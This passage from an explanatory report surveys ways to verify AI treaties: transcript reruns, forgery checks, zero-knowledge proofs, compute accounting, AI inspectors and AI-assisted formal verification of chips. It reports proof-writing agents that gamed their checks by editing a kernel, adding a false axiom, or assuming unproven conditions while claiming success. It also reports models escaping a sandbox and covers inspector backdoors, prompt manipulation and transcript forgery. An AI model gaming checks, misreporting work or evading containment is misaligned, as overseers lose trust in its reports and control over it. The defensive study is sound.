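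*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) comes closer to that situation. Its method lets a customer check a company that fine-tunes (further trains) a secret model. The company divides the model's layers into blocks and gives the customer hashes of the values that pass between blocks. Later the customer picks a few layers and a few training steps, and a protected part of a chip recalculates only that piece, which is small enough to fit there.

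### How much to rerun

Suppose a fraction f of the segments in a transcript is false and the verifier reruns n of them, chosen at random. Each check misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, so:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks catch at least one about 95% of the time, the same as for missing chips in a data centre. If only 0.1% are false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching one, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

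The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the run, but the computing they take depends on how many segments the developer divided the run into. Under the assumptions in the earlier table of hidden clusters, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 4.2 million H100-hours. If the developer saved 10,000 segments, rerunning 300 would take 3% of that, or about five days on 1,000 H100s. With only 1,000 segments, the verifier would have to repeat 30% of the run. But more segments take more storage. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, 10,000 checkpoints fill 20,000 TB, and the verifier also needs the running averages that most training methods keep for each parameter.

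The formula holds only if the verifier chooses the segments after the developer has committed to the whole transcript. A developer who knew the choice in advance could be honest in those 300 segments and lie in the rest. Neither side should be able to influence the draw, so they can each send a hash of a secret number, then reveal the two numbers and combine them to select the segments.

A rerun must also expose a false segment whenever it checks one. If it does so only half the time, the verifier needs 600 checks for the same 95%. The falsified part must also span many segments, but a developer might join the beginning of one run to the end of another, so that only the join is false. With 10,000 segments, 300 checks would find that join 3% of the time. The verifier therefore needs tests that take little compute to run on every segment, as well as reruns of the sample.

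### Why an honest rerun doesn't match exactly

Comparing hashes of the original and repeated results won't work, because the same program can give slightly different answers each time it runs on a GPU. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. A common 32-bit number format keeps about seven digits, so a chip that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0, but it gets 1 if it subtracts first. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads and may combine the partial results in whatever order they finish. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so the differences grow.

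Different chips, drivers and supporting software also round numbers differently. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a mismatch between a rerun's hash and the original's doesn't prove tampering. It suggests ordinary hashes for the stages that repeat exactly, such as preparing the data, and statistical checks for the training itself.

Proof-of-learning allows for the differences by setting a small tolerance. The verifier reruns a short segment of training, so that errors have little time to build up, and accepts the result if its distance from the recorded checkpoint is within the tolerance. In *OVIG*, the customer publishes the tolerance before training begins.

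If one honest segment in 1,000 falls outside the tolerance, 300 checks will produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. A looser tolerance would reduce false alarms but make cheating easier to hide. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which random hardware differences were small compared with the signs of cheating, though there have been few such experiments. They think the randomness could be removed with little overhead when running a finished model, but are less sure this is true of training.

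### Forged transcripts

The original proof-of-learning problem involves a thief who lacks the training records and wants to spend less than the model cost to train, but a government that breaks a treaty has the true records and may be willing to spend twice the cost of the run to hide it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi et al., 2023) therefore sets a stricter standard, under which no forgery should succeed with any feasible amount of computing. The table matches some known forgeries with the checks researchers have proposed.

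| Forgery | Check |
|---|---|
| Report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended | Require every run to start from random numbers that a short, known seed generates |
| Join segments from different runs | Look for sudden jumps between neighbouring checkpoints, across the whole transcript |
| Arrange the data so that training leads to a result prepared in advance | Fix a random data order before training starts |
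| List data that the run never used | Test whether each checkpoint remembers the data it has supposedly just seen |
| Submit "training" code that copies in finished parameters hidden in the data | Require code with the usual structure, and replace parts of it with the verifier's own |

Fixing the data order is the strongest of these defences because it rules out any attack that needs a carefully arranged sequence. But a developer can't fix the order when the model generates its own training data, as it often does in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Shavit pointed out this gap in 2023, and it has become more important as developers rely more on such training.

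Baker and colleagues warn that all these defences are rules of thumb, and someone may find a forgery that passes them. However, the verifier has an advantage because the developer must commit to a transcript before learning which tests it will face. Verifiers can keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. They can also have the records stored securely and retest them years later with better methods, which might deter a government from forging a transcript if it expects to be caught eventually.

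### Proofs that need no rerun

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For training, the developer would commit to the model and data, then publish a short proof that a particular calculation produced the model from the data. Anyone could check the proof without seeing or repeating the calculation.

To make such a proof, the developer writes the calculation as a huge set of equations between whole numbers that wrap around to 0 at a large prime. Most of the work in a neural network consists of long sums of products, which a verifier can check with very little computation using a method called sumcheck. In sumcheck, the prover claims that a formula g(x₁, …, xₙ) adds up to v over all 2ⁿ ways of setting each x to 0 or 1.

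1. The prover sends a simpler formula, g₁(x₁), and claims that it is the sum over all the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = v. It then picks a random number r₁, and the prover must show that the sum with x₁ fixed at r₁ equals g₁(r₁).
3. They repeat this for each variable. After n rounds, the verifier has only one value of g left to check.

If the claimed total is false, the prover has to send a false formula in some round. Two different formulas of this simple kind agree at only a few points, so a check at a random number will almost certainly expose the false one. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

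The verifier does very little, but the prover has to go through every term. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why this is so slow. AI chips are fast at arithmetic on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to commit to every intermediate value. In one system, proving a single fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model required allocating 2.9 TB of memory in total, and the work fit on one 80 GB chip only because the system handled the layers one at a time.

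The table combines figures that Xia and colleagues collected with figures from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The hardware and security settings differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The fine-tuning proofs cover a popular shortcut in which the developer trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to make the proof |
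|---|---|---|
| One step of full training | VGG-11, a small image-recognition network | About 15 minutes |
| One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step |
| One fine-tuning step, in a faster system | Size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| One pass through 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 13 minutes |
| A finished model's result on a 512-token test | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main parts |

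Checking is cheap by comparison. In the faster fine-tuning system, a laptop needed 0.13 seconds to check a combined proof covering 10,000 steps.

Proofs are far too slow for frontier training. If they take 1,000 times as long as the training, 10,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in two and a half weeks would need about 48 years to prove it. The true figure would probably be higher, because proving a full update takes about ten times as many equations as proving an update to only an add-on.

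Sampling would help here too. If a run had 100,000 steps and the developer proved 300 that the verifier chose at random, the proofs would cost about three times as much as the run. A determined government might pay that, but nobody has shown that the methods work on models with a trillion parameters. Memory may become the limit before speed does. Xia and colleagues found that one fine-tuning proof for a 13-billion-parameter model didn't fit on a 40 GB chip but ran on one with 80 GB.

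Rounding is a problem here too, because current systems convert the model to whole numbers before the proof, which then covers only a close copy of the calculation that the GPUs did. A developer would have to train in a number format that suits proofs, or the two sides would again have to agree on a tolerance. Proving that each sampled step is correct also doesn't show that the transcript is the real history of the model.

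Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving a model's test score instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses a test, so the developer can't tailor the model to the test. The proof then shows the model's score. This could support a rule limiting what models can do, but it doesn't reveal how many FLOP went into training. It also suits a company that wants to prove its model is good, whereas a government trying to look compliant could commit to a weaker model and hide the stronger one.

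Proofs are becoming faster, at least for running a finished model. Xia and colleagues list a company's claim that it can prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100 in 0.019 seconds per token, compared with about 0.39 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter system in the table. The claim has not been peer-reviewed. Specialized chips might bring further gains, but only three of the 20 accelerator designs Xia and colleagues reviewed had been tried on a machine learning model. Speeding up one part of a proof also tends to leave another part as the bottleneck.

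### Certificates signed by the chip

Certificates add far less computation than zero-knowledge proofs because the chip only has to sign a statement about what it ran. The statement identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is trustworthy. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that even with confidential computing, a program may send data over the network or write to a disk outside the protected area. Someone therefore has to examine the code as well.

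A working prototype, *AIBoMGen* (2026), records signed hashes of the artifacts from a training job, so that an outsider can later detect changes. So far it handles only small tasks with tables and images.

For treaties, Baker and colleagues sketch a more demanding scheme. The operator would label each job as training or inference and declare which parts of memory hold the model and the data. The system software would check the labels, which is difficult because an operator could disguise a model's parameters as ordinary output. Altered chips could also be added to a cluster of unaltered ones, so each chip would require a certificate from its neighbours before exchanging data. To stop the operator from deleting an unfavourable certificate, each chip would keep a permanent count of how many it had issued.

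Like location checks, all of this depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret from its owner. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. With a transcript, by contrast, the verifier doesn't have to trust the chip that did the training.

### Work that nobody declared

A developer could prove every step of a permitted run while training a forbidden model on other chips at the same site. To rule this out, the verifier has to account for the time of all the chips at the site, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The developer keeps a registry of what its chips did, and the verifier checks the entries.

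The calculation uses the declared FLOP, the chip's top speed, and its utilisation, the share of that speed that it reaches in practice:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (top speed per hour × utilisation)

A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verifiers confirm a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at a utilisation of one third, the run accounts for about 4.2 million of those hours. The other 3 million would be enough for a second run of about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer therefore has to account for them too, perhaps by showing that the chips were off or by providing records of answers to users' questions, which verifiers can sample and rerun in the same way.

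The developer has an incentive to understate its utilisation. If its chips actually reached 50%, the declared run took only 2.8 million chip-hours, and the remaining 1.4 million could do another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the limit in Scher's draft treaty. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to assume the highest plausible utilisation. That protects the verifier but leaves an honest developer with slow software unable to explain all its hours. Utilisation varies from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the job and the software, so the two sides could argue about the right figure for a long time.

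A cheat can also inflate the declared work by listing the same job twice or adding calculations that the chips never performed. Duplicates are easy to look for, but Baker and colleagues think useless calculations would be the hardest of these tricks to detect. Power readings can reduce the scope for such tricks, within the limits that Kimpson and his colleagues measured.

Accounting covers only the chips on the verifier's list, so it can't replace the search for hidden clusters.

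### A computer room that both sides trust

Rerunning training segments exposes the developer's data and model to whoever does it, so Shavit proposed using a trusted cluster, a small set of computers with no connection to any network. The developer first hands over only hashes of its checkpoints and data. Later it brings the checkpoints and data into the cluster, which checks that they match the hashes, reruns the chosen segments and reports little more than pass or fail.

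Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier and the developer's side divide control of the building. The verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the result. The developer's side guards the room, blocks radio signals and checks that nobody carries out a storage device. Diplomats and guards know how to do this kind of security work.

The cluster could be fairly small, since 1,000 H100s would check the example run above in five days. But it must hold a whole model in memory. The parameters of a trillion-parameter model alone would fill the memory of 25 H100s, and training needs several times that much.

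Trust in the chips is harder to establish. A rerun matches the original best on the same kind of chip, but the developer's country may have designed that chip. If China checked an American run on Nvidia hardware, it would have to consider whether a hidden function could recognise the test and return the expected answer. An American verifier would have the same worry about Huawei's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a survey that found no single inspection technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Someone could alter the design, change individual transistors or swap a piece of silicon during packaging, and no update could repair the chip afterwards.

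The verifier could convert the developer's code to run on its own chips, but it would then have to allow for larger rounding differences, which again leaves more room for cheating. Emulating the developer's chip in software would give exact results, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that it would be around 10,000 times slower. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers for this purpose "a tall order."

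Zero-knowledge proofs would make the room unnecessary, so proofs that take less compute are more useful for a treaty than for the cloud customers the research is mainly aimed at.

### Where better mathematics would help

The early debate about pivotal acts asked whether an AI that only proved theorems could do anything decisive. Two results from such an AI would matter here. One is a transcript scheme with a proof that forging a record takes, say, a hundred times as much compute as the training run. The other is a zero-knowledge method whose proofs take ten times as much compute as training, instead of a thousand times. People could check either result without trusting the AI that found it, and the other side's mathematicians could also see any flaw in the argument.

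It may not be possible to prove outright that forging a training transcript takes a lot of computation. Cryptographers can rarely prove this about any task. They usually show that breaking a scheme would mean solving a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades, and nobody has yet tied transcript forgery to such a problem. Advanced AI might find the link. It might also show that transcripts can be forged with little computation, which would be worth knowing before anyone signs a treaty that relies on them.

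Reducing the computation these proofs need is a more ordinary research goal, and people are already making progress on it. Advanced AI would probably speed this up, and might make it possible to prove frontier training runs, rather than only small fine-tuning jobs, during a first agreement. No published argument shows that people couldn't do this without advanced AI.

AI agents can already do much of the remaining work, which includes inventing forgeries and testing them on small models, rewriting training software so that others can rerun it, and measuring how much honest runs differ. The tolerances for those differences also have to hold for runs on tens of thousands of chips, but the data from such runs, like power readings from real data centres, belongs to a few companies.

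Checking transcripts on a trusted cluster is the method closest to being ready for use, and it needs no new theorem if the parties accept tests that a very clever cheater might pass. Shavit suggested in 2023 that companies start publishing hashes of the transcripts of their large training runs. They would not have to reveal anything else, and the hashes wouldn't prove that they had no other runs. But a developer that deletes its checkpoints can't produce them once a treaty requires them.

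## Using an AI system as a confidential inspector

Someone who could read a developer's code, logs, plans and internal messages would need to infer much less from power readings or reruns. Governments are unlikely to let a rival's experts read all that. An AI model might read it instead, give a one-word answer and keep no memory of what it read. AI would then be part of the verification system itself, whereas in most of the other methods it helps people build or run the system.

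In August 2026 the think tank IFP listed "AI inspectors" as one of four kinds of verification technology, along with power meters, mechanisms in chips and reruns. It considered none of them mature and said that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification.

### How an inspection would work

Cryptographers have long studied how two parties can answer a question about their private data without showing it to each other. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the data to a capable model that keeps no memory and can send out only what the parties have agreed. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords unencrypted. The model reads the company's code and database, and can output only "yes" or "no".

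For a treaty, the procedure might go like this:

1. The two sides agree on a model, the exact wording of a question, the material the model will read and the permitted answers, such as "breach" and "no breach".
2. The developer hands over hashes of its files and loads the files into a sealed computer.
3. The model reads the files, perhaps searching the logs or running parts of the code, and gives its answer. A simple filter blocks anything except the permitted answers.
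4. The chip signs a statement that identifies the model, the question, the files and the answer.
5. The operators erase the computer's memory.

Duddu and He (2026) built a prototype of this kind in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They ran three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on an H100 in confidential-computing mode. The signed statements added less than 0.2% to the running time. A second model took 8.6 seconds to screen each answer for secrets, while the answer itself took two or three seconds. But the tasks, such as answering questions about Wikipedia passages, were very different from auditing an AI laboratory.

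*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) is closer to a real inspection. Its "virtual auditor", a language model, searches a private code repository with software tools and returns a signed verdict. One version relies on a frontier model that doesn't yet run inside protected hardware.

### What it could check

Reruns and zero-knowledge proofs can only check rules that someone can write as an exact calculation, such as "this run took less than 10²⁵ FLOP". People can ask an AI model in plain words about rules that nobody can write as a calculation, such as "this team is not trying to build a superintelligence".

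Scher's draft treaty would restrict research as well as large training runs, and Scher acknowledges that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. Suppose a treaty bans research on training models with much less compute. A team trying to make finished models cheaper to run may use much of the same code, but an inspector could usually tell the team's purpose from its plans, results and messages.

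The same reading could help with problems that other methods can't solve. A guarantee processor can't tell whether someone is looking for a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it, but the surrounding documents might show which. An inspector could also notice that a declared calculation served no purpose in the project, which is hard to detect from outside. Baker and colleagues also give the example of checking a model's history to learn whether someone left it open to misuse by training away its safeguards.

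The AI inspector's answer would be an opinion, and the chip's signature wouldn't show that it was right. Shumailov and colleagues concede that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. For counting FLOP, an AI inspector would be a poor substitute for rerunning the computation.

The model can also inspect only what the developer loads. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ways to evade human inspections, such as concealing code or finishing the work in an organisation that never registered as an AI developer. These would work against an AI inspector too. Compute accounting would help, since the inspector could check that the files cover every large job on the declared chips.

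### How much the answers can reveal

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so one answer a week reveals at most 52 bits a year, about as much as six letters of text. This limit holds even if a rival built the inspecting model to leak secrets, provided nothing else leaves the room. At that rate, leaking the weights of a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would take about 300 billion years. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about five years, so developers should keep keys out of the files being inspected.

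The limit depends on exactly what comes out:

| What leaves the room each week | Most it can reveal in a year |
|---|---|
| Yes or no, at a fixed time | 52 bits |
| Yes, no or "can't tell", at a fixed time | 82 bits |
| Yes or no, in any minute of a chosen hour | 359 bits |
| A 200-word explanation | About 500,000 bits |

The third row shows why timing matters. Duddu and He found that an observer could estimate the length of an answer from how long the model took, so they made the model produce the same amount of text every time. Treaty inspectors could hide how long the model took by releasing every answer at a set time, such as noon on Friday.

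The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure its value. A truthful "yes" when asked whether a laboratory has found a way to train with a tenth of the compute could be worth billions of dollars, so both sides would have to approve each question.

A "breach" answer would also lead to demands for a closer look. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an isolated multinational committee could examine material flagged by a related system, which screens what users ask a model. If an inspector wrongly reported a breach 1% of the time, weekly inspections at the 86 sites that Epoch AI had located would produce about 45 false alarms a year. Each would give people a reason to see secrets that the AI was supposed to keep from them.

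### Is the model competent?

In a simple test of competence, Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points. The model had to check whether each network was coloured so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time. It did better at writing code to do the check, which suggests that an inspector should write and run ordinary programs wherever a question has an exact answer.

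The models of 2026 are much stronger. IFP cites a five-to-seven-day project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%. This is evidence that models can do AI research, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can tell when someone is hiding such research.

A better test would be to hide violations in real research archives and count how many the model finds. If the model found all of 300 hidden violations, its miss rate would probably be below 1%, by the same arithmetic as for missing chips. The result would apply only to violations like those in the test, and companies would have to supply the archives.

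The best models might not be available as inspectors. Shumailov and colleagues note that if outsiders have to confirm everything that runs in the protected hardware, the parties can in effect use only open models. IFP estimates that open models lag the frontier by about eight months, so the inspector could be weaker than the AI that a developer uses to conceal its work.

### Has either side planted something in it?

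In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that people can inspect computer code "down to the byte" and prove that it does its job, which they can't do with a human inspector. He describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected shared code and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. His argument works for the ordinary software that loads the files, filters the answers and erases the memory, but not for the model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. For example, the model's makers could have trained it to answer "no breach" whenever a file contains a certain phrase.

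Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries could jointly design an "Evaluations Bot" to test each other's models, so that both sides could trust it to have no such backdoor. Each side could check the training data and rerun parts of the training. But building a capable model together would mean sharing some of the knowledge that both want to protect.

Each government might find it easier to inspect the other with its own model. The verifier could then trust the answer because it built the model. The developer's government wouldn't have to trust the model with its secrets, since only one bit would leave the room. The remaining danger is that the verifier could have its model report a false breach to get its people inside. The accused government could have its own model read the same files, but people would have to settle any disagreement between the two models.

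### Can the developer mislead it?

A developer could put text in its files to manipulate the model. Duddu and He measured a related weakness by writing questions designed to make a model reveal secrets from a document. Depending on the model and the task, unprotected models revealed the secrets word for word in 49% to 100% of cases. Further training and the screening model reduced that to 4% or less. They note that the true rates could be higher, because they counted only secrets their software had identified beforehand.

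Even a 4% success rate would be high if the developer could practise on a copy of the inspector. If each disguise had a 4% chance of working, 100 independent tries would give the developer a 98% chance of finding at least one that worked, which it could then use in the real files. Shumailov and colleagues warn that open models allow this kind of practice.

Secrecy would help, as it does when verifiers test training transcripts. The verifier could keep its model secret and have the developer commit to its files before the inspection. This is another reason for each side to bring its own model, because both sides can practise on a model they have both examined.

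### Can both sides trust the hardware?

An AI inspector would let governments do without some of the tamper-proof hardware that other methods need, but nobody could trust its answers unless it ran on trusted hardware. If the developer has tampered with the chip, the chip can produce a signed "no breach" that the model never gave. If the verifier's country made the chip, the chip might keep a copy of the secrets the model inspects. The model can't rule out these problems by examining its own chip, since an altered chip could also alter what the model reads.

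The published designs mostly assume that the hardware can be trusted. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, and they don't consider attacks that recover secrets from signals such as power use. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against the United States or China. Shumailov and colleagues say the H100 can't guarantee that data in its memory stays confidential or is erased afterwards, so operators would have to isolate the machine and switch it off and on again. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, decades of arms-control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both sides trusted, though each was willing to trust its own chips.

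That suggests the same division of work as in a trusted cluster, with the verifier's chips in a room that the developer's side guards. The machine's only output could be a lamp that turns red or green. If the machine never leaves the room, the 52-bit limit holds even if nobody erases its memory, because stored data can get out only through the lamp.

Physical walls would also protect against the model itself. IFP reports that in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal sandbox, a software enclosure meant to contain them, and attacked outside services. Scher and Thiergart warn that a model capable enough for some of these tasks may not be trustworthy. Few governments would let such a model inspect their secrets if only software contained it.

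### Human inspectors under the same rules

Human inspectors could follow nearly the same procedure. They could read the files in a guarded room, live in seclusion until they finished, and report only "breach" or "no breach". Nuclear inspectors have accepted narrow roles before. For two decades, Americans stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians did the same in Utah.

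Unlike the AI system, human inspectors go home and remember what they read. An inspector who understood a rival's new training method could write it down years later, and no secrecy rule would limit the leak to 52 bits. Reading a million lines of code at 300 lines an hour would also take one person about two working years, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* points out that inspectors would need specialised knowledge of AI. But people can question the staff, a hidden phrase in a file won't change their verdict, and governments have long experience of vetting them.

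In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that AI could become capable of this kind of confidential work in one to four years. 2026 models are probably good enough to search an archive and flag passages that need explaining. They don't seem ready to decide on their own whether a government has broken a treaty, because nobody has shown that they can resist deception by a state that writes the files they read.

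A first agreement could use both an AI model and human inspectors. If the model flagged one line in a thousand, a small secluded team from both countries could read the thousand lines flagged out of a million in an afternoon. The model could miss many suspicious passages and still be useful, since a banned research programme would probably leave more than one.

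## Using AI to design and check secure chips and firmware

Licensing circuits, guarantee processors and sealed computers for inspections all need hardware and firmware that a hostile owner can't subvert. AI agents can write a lot of both in a few weeks, but it is harder to show that none of it lets the owner cheat. Testers can't try every input, and an attacker needs only one they missed. Formal verification covers every input, but until recently it took so much expert labour that few teams used it.

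### Proving one small property

Suppose a chip has a computing allowance that only a signed permit can increase. Its firmware has two routines. *Work* subtracts 1 from the allowance for each unit of computing. *Renew* checks a permit's signature and, if it is valid, adds the permit's amount to the allowance.

The engineers want to be sure that the allowance never increases without a valid signature. They first turn that sentence into a specification, a statement precise enough for a computer to check. A common form is {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before the program C runs, Q is true afterwards. If a is the allowance at the start, the specification has two parts:

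{allowance = a} *Work* {allowance ≤ a}

{allowance = a, signature invalid} *Renew* {allowance = a}

The proof then has to cover every case:

1. When the signature is invalid, *Renew* skips the addition, so the allowance is still a.
2. *Work* leaves an allowance of a − 1, which is less than a.
3. Nothing else changes the allowance, so no series of steps, however long, can raise it without a valid signature.

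The second step would fail in a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step. The chip stores the allowance as a 32-bit number that can't be negative, so subtracting 1 from 0 wraps around to 4,294,967,295. A chip that had used up its allowance could then do more than four billion units of unauthorized work. The engineers would have to make *Work* stop at zero. Ordinary tests would probably miss the flaw unless somebody ran the allowance all the way down.

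The third step takes far more work to prove. Another program on the same processor might overwrite the allowance in memory, so the engineers must also prove that the kernel, the core software that keeps programs apart, prevents this.

### The cost of proving a kernel

The usual point of comparison is seL4, a small kernel that its developers proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle. It has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly, the human-readable form of machine code. The original proof ran to roughly 200,000 lines of Isabelle, and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the work at about 20 person-years. Later work extended the proof to show that programs on seL4 can't read or alter each other's data without permission.

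Researchers test AI on seL4 by asking a model to write new proofs of theorems that people have already proved. Earlier, GPT-4 proved 27% of 340 theorems. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model (7 billion parameters) that proved 52% of 660. A month later, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 78% on a different selection. In that system, a model suggests one step at a time, Isabelle tries it, and other software drops any line of proof for which it finds a counterexample. The system cut experts' proof-writing effort by 71% on average when they worked with it.

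These tests leave out much of the job, because people had already written the theorems and a large library of supporting results. Even with this help, general-purpose chatbots did badly. He and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 a theorem that a person had proved in three short steps, and both misused the commands and cited results that didn't exist.

Agents do better because they can run the proof assistant, read the errors and keep trying for days. F\* is a programming language built around proofs. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, part of its tutorial, dates this improvement to late 2025, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became available inside coding tools.

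In the most thorough example so far, two MIT computer scientists and their Claude Code agents verified xv6, a kernel that universities use for teaching, in 102 days (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*). The proof covers the compiled machine code, so it would also expose a compiler error. It uses a detailed mathematical model of a processor built to the open RISC-V specification, and it accounts for several cores running at once, interrupts and sudden power cuts. One of its theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can only print "hello world" or one of a few listed errors.

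Even if both authors worked full-time for all 102 days, they spent less than one person-year, at 220 working days a year. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, so the human labour per line was at most about a fifteenth of seL4's. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the team also rented some servers.

The comparison is rough. The xv6 proof covers multiple cores, and devices that write directly to memory, both of which the seL4 proof leaves out. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from an existing logic and an existing model of the processor, and they did not prove that one program can't spy on another. A guarantee processor would also need that proof because it holds secret signing keys.

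Some of the agents' work might carry over to governance hardware. About 265,000 of their roughly 1.27 million lines of definitions and proofs deal with the processor and the logic rather than with xv6 in particular. OpenTitan and Caliptra, the open designs that engineers could adapt for a guarantee processor, also use RISC-V.

The rules on governance chips might also change every few months, and each change would need a new proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich switched to a new xv6 version 26 times during the project. An agent typically took about 35 minutes to repair the proof. The slowest repair took 12 hours, after a change to what a routine was supposed to do.

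*SafeJIT* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and one researcher took four weeks to build and prove an engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. The first version, for RISC-V, took about ten working days.

### When an agent can't find the proof

The xv6 agents once got stuck proving a claim about the routine that sets up new files. On one attempt, the agent edited the kernel to make the claim easier to prove. On another, it added the claim as an axiom, which the proof assistant accepts without proof. The claim was false because of a bug elsewhere in the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich caught the edit because the agent had no permission to change the official version of xv6, and they caught the axiom because an automatic report lists everything the main theorem assumes.

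A third problem took longer to notice. The agents had proved a theorem meant to show that xv6 recovers from a crash, but it assumed that the machine started with its original disk contents after every reboot, so it proved nothing about recovery. The agents had recorded this in a long design document that neither author had read in full.

Tobias Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, ran into the same problem with other models. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 wrote encryption, digital signatures and secure network protocols that run without a conventional operating system, much as firmware does. When an agent couldn't prove some conditions in an early module, it told the checking tool to assume them and reported success. Philipp banned this, and the agent then started excluding difficult code from the check. He enforces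 the rules partly by reading the code, because some exclusions are legitimate.

The tool confirmed 49,280 conditions, about 5,000 of them for a component that a person had written. One encryption module, FrodoKEM, took about six hours of human supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable module. That is about one-fortieth of the labour, or one-twentieth if the hours spent on review and on teaching the agent are included. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative.

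For most modules, however, the proof shows only that the program can't crash in certain ways or touch memory it shouldn't. For a few, such as AES encryption, it also shows that the code computes the right answer. The module for LMS, a signature scheme that suits firmware updates, also has a proof that a genuine signature from a new key passes the check. But a licence counter needs a guarantee that a forged signature fails.

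### Rewriting firmware in a safer language

Much firmware is written in C, which lets a program keep using memory it has already released. Attackers often exploit such mistakes. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most of them before the program can run, so translating firmware from C to Rust is one way to make it safer.

Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, shows how fast AI can help move a large program to another language. The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer as C does. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how he moved it to Rust, mostly with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his estimate that a small team would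 have needed a year.

The accounts of the timing are second-hand. Vanek writes in *Bun's million-line Rust rewrite is now mainline* that an early version passed 99.8% of Bun's tests within six days and that Sumner adopted the new code on 14 May. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Sumner had been promising a write-up since 9 May, and that this wait had lasted much longer than the rewrite. Willison (2026) also describes trial runs before the full translation and reviews meant to find faults in the output. By 19 July, Willison had found signs that the Rust version was running on millions of devices.

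Rust should remove many of the crashes that worried Sumner. The link blog skybrian-links quotes him as writing that a large share of Bun's bugs came from using memory after freeing it, freeing it twice or forgetting to free it. Rust's compiler now rejects the first two, and its automatic clean-up prevents most of the third.

The rewrite shows much less about security. Bun's existing tests check whether the new program behaves like the old one, so a security hole that nobody had written a test for could survive the translation. If the old version of a licensing program accepted expired permits, a faithful copy in Rust would accept them too. Rust's compiler also relaxes some checks in blocks marked "unsafe", and Vanek relays one count of 13,000 such blocks in the new Bun. Firmware would need some of these blocks because it has to control hardware directly.

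Rust wouldn't necessarily catch the licence counter's flaw either. In an ordinary release build, subtracting 1 from a 32-bit zero still gives 4,294,967,295.

### Designing and testing circuits

Engineers describe a circuit as text in a hardware description language such as Verilog, and other software turns the text into a layout for the factory. AI models often fail when they get only one attempt at writing this text. *LLM-FSM* (2026) tested 18 models, from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, on circuits that follow rules to move between a fixed set of states. A licensing circuit works this way, with states such as "running" and "waiting for a permit". On average the models got 41% right. Results depended heavily on the format. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 70% when it listed the states in a structured outline before writing the circuit, and 18% when it had to use SystemC, a higher-level language.

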